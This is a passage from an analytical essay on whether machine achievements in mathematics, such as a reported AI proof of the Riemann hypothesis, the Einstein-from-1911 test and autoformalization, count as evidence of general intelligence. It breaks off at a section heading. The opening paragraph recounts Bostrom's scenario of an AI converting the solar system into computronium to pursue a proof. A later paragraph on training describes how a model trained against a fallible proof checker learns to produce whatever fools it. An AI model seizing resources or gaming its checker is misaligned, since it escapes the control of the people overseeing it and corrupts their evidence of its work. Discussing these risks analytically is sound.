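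Writers on the dangers of AI had been using the Riemann hypothesis for much longer, as an example of a goal that people might give a machine. Williams summarizes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI agent asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to work on the proof. The entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says that the idea may come from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, and refers readers to a fuller discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Any sufficiently hard problem could replace the hypothesis, and the scenario is equally bad if the machine never finds a proof, so the hypothesis does not serve as a definition of AGI, a condition for it or an indicator of it.

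In a November 2026 statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, Yudkowsky treats the hypothesis as a test, calling it "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign". Yudkowsky writes that after earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easier for it. That doubt is weaker when people chose the problem beforehand.

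Proving a conjecture named in advance is stronger evidence of general ability than proving any famous conjecture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 famous conjectures and that a narrow system has an independent 5% chance of proving each one. The chance that it proves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A proof of just any of the 50 would therefore be very weak evidence of general ability, and a proof of the one named in advance would be much stronger, because a narrow system would have only a 5% chance of producing it. If people had named five conjectures and would accept a proof of any of them, that chance would be 23%.

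It therefore matters who picked the Riemann hypothesis in advance and what else they picked. Yudkowsky gives no examples. Bostrom's scenario doesn't count, because he makes no claim about what a proof would indicate. Kontorovich picked the hypothesis in advance, but as something to hope for. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids the problem by publishing its list. Skuse describes its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* as 15 questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, with answers that would range from moderately interesting results to major breakthroughs.

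Even if everyone had named the hypothesis as a warning sign, that would not make proving it a definition of AGI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. He worries about what the same process might produce next, because he expects the methods to generalize.

"AI solves the Riemann hypothesis" also leaves open how much of the work people may do, which the Leibniz Prize committee had at least tried to specify. It also tests for originality only indirectly. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected link between separate fields. But that is a prediction, and a proof without any new idea would also pass.

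### Autoformalization

In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy argued that learning to translate ordinary mathematics into formal proofs is a promising way for a system to acquire general-purpose reasoning. In a bolder draft from July 2019, he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and said the best chance of achieving this was to create a superhuman mathematician first.

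Szegedy gives three reasons for not building a system that works only with formal statements. People have formalized very little mathematics, so the system would soon run short of exercises. If it developed its own definitions, its mathematics would be alien to people and hard to decipher. And someone would have to formalize each new subject by hand before the system could work on it. A system that can read and translate textbooks and papers avoids all three problems.

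The simplest version of the plan has two parts, a translator and a theorem prover. The translator reads a statement in ordinary language and writes several candidate formal versions of it. The prover tries to prove or refute each one. The system then trains the translator on the candidates that turn out to be correct but not trivial. Better translation provides more material for the prover, and a better prover can fill larger gaps in the arguments the translator reads.

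Szegedy admits that "not trivial" is somewhat vague, and the whole plan depends on it. A bad translator might turn "there are infinitely many primes" into "for every *n* there is a number at least as big as *n*", which is true and easy to prove but has nothing to do with primes. If the system trains on enough sentences like that, its translations will get steadily worse. The system might also get very good at one branch of mathematics and never move on to another.

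Szegedy claims in the draft that a system that could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics would be "a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence", while a system built to do well in one area would not. He doesn't say that autoformalization is itself AGI. This is close to a sufficient condition, and it requires breadth. Neither EQP nor a machine that had proved the Riemann hypothesis but could do nothing else would meet it.

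The argument for the condition is that anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, so a system that can learn every branch of mathematics could probably learn all sciences "once they are formalized precisely". This leaves out the work of formalizing a question in the first place. Simon's executive, drafting a sick-leave policy, has to decide what the policy should achieve and for whom, and most of the work would be done by the time anyone could formalize the question.

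The level of ability Szegedy has in mind is also a problem. The newsletter post *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* asks which humans Szegedy means when he predicts a "human level" reasoning engine. His draft suggests he means the best in the world in most established fields of mathematics. But no individual reaches that level, since by his account mathematicians spend years becoming expert in just a few fields.

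Lean can't check that a translation is faithful, as the false statement of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, so a person has to compare it with the original. The Topos Institute (2026) puts this problem first among four challenges for large-scale autoformalization.

### New concepts

Szegedy also considered training a mathematical system by letting it explore freely and rewarding it for finding interesting statements. But nobody knows how to define "interesting" for a machine. A field that fascinated people a century ago may look trivial now, and people can't easily tell whether an obscure one will ever have applications. Lenat had the same problem with AM's Worth scores.

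Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, thinks that originating concepts is the difficult part of mathematics that would reveal the most about general intelligence, and that a machine that did it would be a fairly strong indicator of such intelligence. Benson-Tilsen also expects machines to make large gains wherever they can progress by working through the algebra, but doesn't think those gains reveal much about whether AGI is near.

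The argument rests on the breadth of categories such as "programming", which covers both adjusting a website and inventing a new algorithm. A machine that can do the first may be nowhere near doing the second. "Proving something new" likewise includes some very routine work. Benson-Tilsen later said, in reply to a question, that AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed this view very little and were hard to evaluate.

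Benson-Tilsen also applies the same warning to concepts. There may be many new concepts that would interest mathematicians and that a machine could find without being much closer to general intelligence. AM suggests this is a real possibility, since it proposed a topic that Lenat went on to study, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. To exclude such cases, the indicator has to require that the concept originates with the machine, and not with its programmer's heuristics or, for a language model, its training text. That is difficult to establish. It would be more impressive if mathematicians started taking many concepts from a machine's reasoning and building theories on them, which Benson-Tilsen says would be surprising and alarming.

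### A theory from 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also long wanted AGI to invent its own hypotheses or conjectures, "not just prove existing ones". He described this as a benchmark for AGI in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. He asked whether a machine could have invented Go, as well as playing it at the level of a world champion, and whether one could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

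At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis turned the last question into a test of whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could independently arrive at something like general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." As worded, this makes passing the test sufficient for AGI.

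By October, 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, was describing a version with a cutoff of 1901 instead of 1911, in which the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity and *E* = *mc*². In that account, only a system that passes deserves the word "general", so passing has become a necessary condition as well. The change of date matters a lot because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. A system trained on the knowledge of 1911 could start from both ideas, which a 1901 cutoff would exclude.

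Hassabis also defines AGI by breadth. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the Einstein test alongside a definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as insisting on every cognitive ability that humans have: "And I mean all." On that definition, deriving general relativity would guarantee AGI only if any system that could do it also had every other human cognitive ability, such as understanding a joke. Hassabis may believe this, but without an argument for it, the test is only an indicator of AGI, though perhaps a very strong one.

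*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the best case for the strength of this test. It starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter, in which an intuitive jump leads from experience up to a set of axioms, and deduction leads back down to consequences that people can test. Proving theorems is the deductive part. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly do that part of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that such models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. Einstein had too little data to infer the axioms from patterns in observations, and he couldn't have deduced them because axioms are premises.

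The historical half of this argument is more convincing than the half about machines. Einstein must have done something other than generalize from data, but it doesn't follow that a language model can't do it too. The experiment Hassabis proposed could help settle whether it can.

The Einstein test would be hard to run cleanly. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that Nick Levine and colleagues trained on material from before 1930. Archives contain wrong dates and digitization introduces errors, and the model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s. A single misdated physics textbook could ruin the test. Prompts can also give hints. Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900, then told it about the elevator thought experiment. The model mostly failed anyway, but a success after that hint would have meant less. Failure is also hard to interpret, because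 a model restricted to old texts has much less to learn from than Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

### Lists of tasks

A narrow system can pass a single task more easily than a list of tasks. In October 2024 *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Such a system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", which he takes to mean that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. It can also use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, control laboratory equipment, work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and run as millions of copies. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition in January 2026.

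Amodei stipulates this definition, and it makes proving theorems necessary but not sufficient. A machine that had proved the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't write extremely good novels would not qualify. The mathematical requirement is very loose, since Amodei doesn't say which theorems, how many, or how important they have to be, and many problems are open only because nobody has bothered to work on them. The other requirements partly make up for this, but the definition can't be more precise than its vaguest requirement, and people will not agree on when a novel is extremely good.

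The mathematician Emily Riehl believes that no single test can capture what "doing mathematics" means, and proposes 19 tests, each with named judges, in *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*. They assess whether a machine does meaningful mathematical work, and Riehl makes no claim about AGI. In the grading test, a machine has to catch every mistake in a class's homework without inventing any, and the students, teaching assistants and instructor judge the result. In the collaborator test, it has to contribute an idea worth acknowledging in a published paper, and its human co-authors and the journal's editors decide whether it has. Riehl thought that existing systems could already pass some of the tests, and that others might take decades.

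Riehl also proposes that nobody should accept a machine's proof until it exists in both ordinary language and formal code, the code has passed the proof assistant's checks, and human experts have vetted both versions. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code without a conventional paper, so under this rule it should not yet have been accepted.

### Precision and originality

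Riehl's last three tests require an original proof, an original theorem and an original definition. The proof assistant Lean, the maintainers of the formal library, and a journal's referees and editors judge all three, but Lean can check less of each successive test. If the theorem has already been stated, Lean can check whether the machine has proved it. If the machine also chooses the statement, Lean can confirm that it is true but not that it matters. With a definition, Lean can confirm little more than that it makes sense and that the examples satisfy it. It would accept "numbers with exactly 17 divisors", which are only the sixteenth powers of primes, as readily as "numbers with exactly two divisors", which are the primes themselves. Riehl's hardest versions require a proof, theorem or definition that mathematicians consider beautiful, which no program can check.

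A computer can decide whether a machine has succeeded only if someone has defined success beforehand, and the machine doesn't have to think of anything that definition already supplies. An open problem partly avoids this limitation, because a fixed statement can have a very original proof. The Einstein test avoids it differently, by asking for a discovery that Einstein has already made. Physicists can compare the machine's answer with his, but they have to keep his away from the machine.

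The rankings below are judgments. One ranks tasks by how easy it is to decide whether the machine has succeeded, with 1 the easiest, and the other by how much originality they demand, with 1 the most. Autoformalization is a partial exception to the pattern that tasks demanding less originality are easier to check, because it demands the least originality but people still need to check the translation.

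| Task | Role | Who or what decides | Precision | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal, under the Grand Challenge rules | Indicator | Lean | 1 | 4 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Indicator (of danger) | Lean, once experts have vetted the statement | 2 | 3 |
| Autoformalization | Path to AGI; sufficient only if the system can learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics | Lean, and people who compare the translation with the original | 3 | 5 |
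| General relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | Sufficient condition, as worded | Physicists, and whoever checks the training data for leaks | 4 | 1 |
| A new mathematical concept | Indicator | Mathematicians, perhaps over many years | 5 | 2 |

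## Why mathematics was picked as the test

People who want to test a machine's intelligence keep choosing mathematics because it has several properties that most other work lacks. A new theorem can't have been copied, there is always a harder problem, a single mistake invalidates a long argument, the machine needs no body, and a computer can check the answer. Computer checking matters most because it also makes it unusually easy to train machines to do mathematics.

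### A new theorem can't have been copied

A proof that nobody has found cannot be in a machine's training text, whereas questions very similar to those on a law exam may be. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, was an early test of whether a machine could find new mathematics. It searched for cap sets, which are sets of grid points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (lines can wrap around the edges of the grid). The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Its developers argued that beating a record shows that a result is "truly new". Dean and Naibo (2024) add in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that the model had trained on computer code that apparently had nothing to do with cap sets.

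A proof can be new even if most of its ideas are not. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a program that two other mathematicians had started. So people already had an approach, but human mathematicians also build on each other's methods. If the experts who knew those methods had not yet managed to combine them into a proof, combining them was a large part of the difficulty.

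The general worry is older than language models. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replied that this described the machines she knew about but did not rule out an original machine. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching.

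Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing wrote that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who consider this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. His reply applies especially well to mathematics, because every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Anyone who denies that working out consequences can be original must also deny that Euclid was original.

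Turing also pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine often has little idea what is going on inside it. That is true of Claude, whose developers did not write its mathematical methods the way Lenat wrote AM's heuristics. So Lovelace's objection is weaker against Claude than against AM, although it is still fair to ask how much of a particular proof came from people.

### There is always a harder problem

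Mathematics doesn't run out of problems, so in principle it can always be used to compare machines with people, and with each other, however good they get. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a response to an AI result in geometry, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers asks whether people can still find more complex proofs than AI can. He suggests measuring complexity by some version of Kolmogorov complexity "modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and "modulo experts" presumably means leaving out whatever an expert would already know.

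Without some such measure, it is hard to say which of two proofs is the greater achievement. Length is a poor guide. For example, in 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a computer to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be colored red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Dean and Naibo put the proof at over 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read.

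A fairly short program can generate all 200 terabytes of that proof, so Gowers's measure would rank it much lower than its length suggests, which seems right. But no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Gowers assumes that someone has worked out the details of his version. So although mathematics has no upper limit on difficulty, there is not yet an agreed way to measure that difficulty.

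### One mistake ruins a long argument

A proof is less tolerant of error than an essay, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. If a machine gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that a sign error later led to the retraction of three. A long, correct proof therefore looks like good evidence of the reliability a machine would need for other long tasks.

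However, a machine doesn't need to be reliable if a program checks its work. Suppose the machine gets each step right half the time, and the program immediately rejects every wrong step. The machine will finish a 1,000-step proof in about 2,000 attempts at individual steps. Without the program, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

But a checker that accepts a step as valid doesn't show that the step is useful. Turing noted that the rules of logic permit a very large number of steps at each stage of an argument, and that choosing well among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound and a fallacious one. If a machine had a checker while it worked, a long proof is better evidence that it can choose useful steps than that it reasons carefully.

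### No body or laboratory

Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in "all purely intellectual fields" and wondered where to start. Many people favored an abstract activity, such as chess. The alternative was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought researchers should try both. Mathematics is abstract like chess, so a machine that can't see or move can still prove a theorem, and its failures can't be due to poor motor control.

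The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that thought can be separated from the body so easily. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that human thinking draws on hunger, pain, fear and desire, which cameras and mechanical limbs would not supply. He thinks traits such as taste, empathy and competitiveness affect which questions people pursue and what they consider worth creating.

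Turing's example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, partly answers Klainerman's point. It shows that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions, though Keller still had a body and felt hunger. A better reply is that Klainerman's point applies mostly to choosing questions, since it is hard to think of a step in a proof that only someone who has been hungry could find. The test does leave out physical work, such as fixing a car, which matters to anyone whose definition of AGI still includes such jobs.

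Working without a laboratory also saves time. A chemist may wait weeks for an experimental result, while a machine working on a proof can find out almost immediately whether its latest attempt succeeded.

### A computer can check the answer

Claude and Alpöge took months to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, people exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file, and an independent checking program called nanoda accepted all of it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Another program took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Dozens of people reported compiling the code themselves, and their exported files were identical. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic can do the same on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

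Mathematicians had begun to rely on such checks before the Riemann proof appeared. Computational Complexity describes them using these checks as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a readable account of it. It also says that Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not finished verifying it.

Formal verification does not entirely remove the need to trust a judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not claim to know that such a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are taking somebody's word for it, but this authority is unusually easy to test. Different people wrote the checking programs,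 which have no personal or commercial stake in the result, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument, so Lean can accept the translation even if the original is wrong. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written one. This makes little difference to the test, because if the formal statement is right and the formal proof is valid, a machine has proved the theorem even if the written proof is wrong. The mismatch does matter to readers who want to learn from the written proof why the theorem is true.

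A looser use of Lean can mislead people about which theorem the code covers. Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never said otherwise.

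### Training against a checker

Training by reward needs only problems and a way to score attempts at them, so a developer with a proof checker can use formal statements that nobody has proved. The model writes hundreds of attempted proofs of each statement and is rewarded for those the checker accepts. The developer adds harder statements as the model improves.

The process can start with a model that nearly always fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt to prove a statement has a 1% chance of success. Then 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. After training on this and other successes, the model might succeed 20% of the time. It might also prove a harder statement once in 1,000 attempts, up from once in 100,000, so that statement starts to yield correct proofs to train on too.

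The check has to be fast because a million statements with 500 attempts each require 500 million checks. At an hour per check, a human referee would need about 250,000 working years. A thousand processors that each took one second per check would finish in under six days.

The check also has to be reliable. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and the model can correctly prove a statement only once in 100,000 attempts, about 99% of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Training will then make the model better at producing whatever fooled the checker. Lean is much more reliable than that, but it can still be fooled. A contributor to the Lean community's archive recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, others immediately thought of ways to cheat it.

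A checker also makes up for a shortage of training examples. Tao told Epoch AI that many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers, and that mathematicians publish only the best proofs of their best theorems. Those papers contain few failed attempts for a model to learn from. A formal checker can supply huge numbers of new proofs, along with failed attempts labeled as such. Epoch AI cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a system that used formal verification to generate training data.

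FunSearch used a check differently, to guide a search without changing the model. The model wrote short programs that ranked the points of the grid. A fixed procedure then went through the points in that order and added each one unless it completed a line. The size of the resulting cap set was the program's score. FunSearch prompted the model with two high-scoring programs to write another, and kept the new one if it scored well. It repeated this about 2.5 million times. Checking a set of 512 points is easy, because there are only 130,816 pairs and each pair determines the one point that would complete its line. Trying every possible set of points in the grid was impossible, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ of them.

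### What follows for the test

Some people chose mathematics as the test because a computer can mark it. Automatic marking also let developers train systems for the test almost without limit, which those people probably did not intend. A reliable checker that takes little compute makes a system without general ability more likely to find a proof, so the proof is weaker evidence of general ability. Anyone who judged that likelihood by how hard the theorem is for humans would have badly underestimated it, because no human has had 500 million marked attempts to learn from.

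The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero could become far better than any human by playing against itself, yet nobody concluded from this that it could run a hospital. Mathematics is much broader than chess, and its skills may carry over to other work more than chess skills did, which experiments can measure. But if a system trained against a checker, its proof is weaker evidence that it can do work that nobody can check easily, such as Simon's executive drafting a sick-leave policy.

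Even within mathematics, a system could be superhuman at proving theorems and mediocre at deciding which ones are worth proving, because it is hard to reward a machine for being interesting. Szegedy and *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) both raise this difficulty. Klainerman makes a similar point by asking what the loss function, the number that training tries to minimize, would be for discovering calculus.

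Keeping the test problem secret doesn't help much. It stops a machine from memorizing the answer, but the machine can still practice on any number of other problems, which Lean can mark just as well. A tester could pick a task with no quick check, such as inventing a valuable concept, but would then have to trust human judges. A compromise is a task that experts can judge once but nobody can mark half a billion times. Hassabis's Einstein test is roughly like this.

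A defender of the theorem test can fairly reply that students also practice on marked exercises, and that nobody thinks less of their proofs for it. Such training doesn't make a system's proofs any worse, but it does make them weaker evidence of what else the system can do.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematical objection

An older argument treats mathematics as special for the opposite reason, claiming that machines must fall short of people there. It relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which concerns systems of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check proofs in them. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. If a consistent system of this kind covers basic arithmetic, there is some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

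Gödel found a way to write, using only arithmetic, a statement *G* that amounts to "this system contains no proof of *G*". If the system contained a proof of *G*, it could also prove by arithmetic that this proof exists, which is the negation of *G*. A consistent system therefore has no proof of *G*. This is what *G* states, so *G* is true. So a person seems able to see that *G* is true even though the system can't prove it.

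Turing called this the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines, and preferred a version based on his own work. In that version, a machine is given a description of another machine and asked whether the other machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. Every machine will get some of these questions wrong or never answer them. The objection is that human minds have no such limit.

Turing's short reply was that people had asserted this without proof. He didn't want to dismiss the objection so quickly, though, and granted that catching a machine out gives a genuine feeling of superiority. But people often answer questions wrongly too, and someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once, because a cleverer one might be able to answer the question.

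In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that he only needed to beat one machine at a time. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine is equivalent to Lucas's mind. Lucas constructs the machine's Gödel sentence *G*, which he can see is true but the machine can't prove, so the machine is not equivalent to his mind. If the other person adds *G* to the machine's axioms, that makes a new machine with a new *G*, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

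In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Roger Penrose applied the argument to mathematicians collectively. He reasoned that because mathematicians can convince one another of their results, any procedure they used to judge mathematical truth must be shared. If they knew what that procedure was and trusted it, they could construct its *G*, see that it was true, and so go beyond the procedure. He concluded that mathematical insight is not computation and suggested that it depends on undiscovered physics.

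The standard rebuttal is that seeing that *G* is true requires knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if this system is consistent, then *G*", and a machine can prove that too. People may be justifiably confident that a simple system is consistent. But a system that matched a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent.

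No one knows that human reasoners are consistent, either. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, tried to derive arithmetic from axioms that seemed obvious to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Lucas replied that people withdraw contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a machine can also withdraw an axiom that leads to a contradiction. The argument works only if people are consistent and know that they are, and the evidence for that is poor.

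Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would give no reason to expect a machine to fail the theorem test. Alpöge and Claude's proof uses axioms that mathematicians already accept, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop anyone from finding a proof that exists. The proof also doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose, whose argument is about statements that a given system can't prove.

### Is finding proofs too hard in general?

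A related argument from computer science involves no claim that people have any special power. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it has a proof. A slow, exhaustive search would still find any proof that exists, but Klainerman points out that it may go on forever if there is none.

Restricting the subject doesn't necessarily help. A program can settle every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. In 1974, however, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such program needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps for some statements of length *n*, once *n* is large enough, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *c* were 0.1, a statement 100 symbols long could require about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

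Dean and Naibo updated this argument in 2024, arguing that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computing system and that AI will not substantially change that. They considered the successes they examined, including the Robbins problem, the red and blue numbers and the cap sets, to be refined forms of brute force. Each involved searching for a finite object and testing whether it worked. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about every whole number, which no single example can prove. They allowed that a program could search for a formal proof, since that is also an object, but thought that an automated solution to a famous open problem might be "a long way off", and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared about two years later.

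The mathematics they relied on is still correct, but it concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest statements of a given length, and doesn't establish how hard any particular statement is. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, a program that only prints "true" answers it correctly. Complexity theory measures how the work grows over an infinite family of questions, while mathematicians work on a tiny and far from random selection of them.

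Dean and Naibo acknowledge this gap and compare it to testing whether a number is prime. Numbers that are one less than a power of 2 have long had a special test that is much easier than the general methods, so someone who cared only about those numbers would find the problem easier than its general difficulty suggests. The questions mathematicians choose may likewise be easier than average, or they may be harder. Mathematicians tend to work on problems that connect to existing theories and seem to have some hope of a solution, so the problems they choose are probably easier.

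The problem of the red and blue numbers shows how large the difference can be. Heule and colleagues turned the question into a logical formula with 3,745 true-or-false variables. Trying every combination would mean checking 2³⁷⁴⁵ cases, and nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of exponential growth for all formulas. Their program still settled this one with about four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores.

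The worst case also can't distinguish machines from people, because it is equally hard for both. Human mathematicians have found many thousands of proofs despite it. Predicting which open problems a machine will solve would require a theory of how hard the questions people naturally ask tend to be. Rabin pointed out the need for such a theory in 1974, and fifty years later Dean and Naibo knew of no systematic attempt to develop one.

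## What one domain can and cannot show about generality

Mathematics is only one field, though it may be an unusually convenient one for testing machines. How far success in mathematics counts toward general intelligence depends on the definition used, and the main definitions lead to very different conclusions. Under at least one, proving the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to a system's score.

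### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed dozens of informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
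- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess, a maze, or a proof checker that pays out for a correct proof.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
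- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, and should on average gain by doing so.

A specialist does badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. An environment might have two buttons and reward the agent whenever it presses a different one from last time. A program that remembers its last couple of moves and their rewards will soon start alternating. Deep Blue can't learn to do this because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that even a very crude learning program is more intelligent than Deep Blue, since it can exploit some regularity in almost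 every environment.

Whether a mathematics specialist scores higher than a generalist can depend on exactly how the environments are weighted. In an invented example with only three environments, the specialist earns the full reward for proving theorems and very little in the other two, while the generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight in language A | Weight in language B |
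|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| Finding the way around a strange city | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Bargaining over a price | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |

With the weights from language A, the specialist scores 0.275 and the generalist 0.25, so the specialist ranks as more intelligent. With the weights from language B, the specialist scores about 0.16 and the generalist still scores 0.25, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed. The weights differ because the length of the shortest program depends on the language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. A language with built-in commands for logic can describe theorem proving briefly, and one with built-in maps can describe cities briefly.

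Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any rule of behavior a computer could follow, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine under which following the rule scores almost as high as any agent can. They construct an environment that gives no reward after an agent departs from the rule, then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped invent, "entirely subjective". The machines in their proof are contrived, and it would be reasonable to insist on a natural one, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural.

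Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the score. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Running them all isn't enough, because some may never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) therefore lists incomputability as one of the measure's two main limitations. A tester can still estimate the score by generating environments at random and trying the agent in each, as Legg and Hutter suggested. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tried to make this approach practical.

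Under a reasonable choice of machine, formal mathematics would probably get far more weight than most human affairs, but both weights would be minute. An environment's weight depends on how complicated it is to describe, not on how hard it is to succeed there. A set of axioms and a proof checker make a fairly short program, whereas a simulation of an office full of people would be enormous. However, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, about a dozen characters of text, settle almost the whole score. If theorem proving took 1,000 bits to describe, a perfect mathematician would gain at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ from it, or about 1 part in 10³⁰¹. On this measure hardly any recognizable human skill counts for much by itself, although an agent with a very high score would presumably have many such skills.

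### Ten abilities at 10% each

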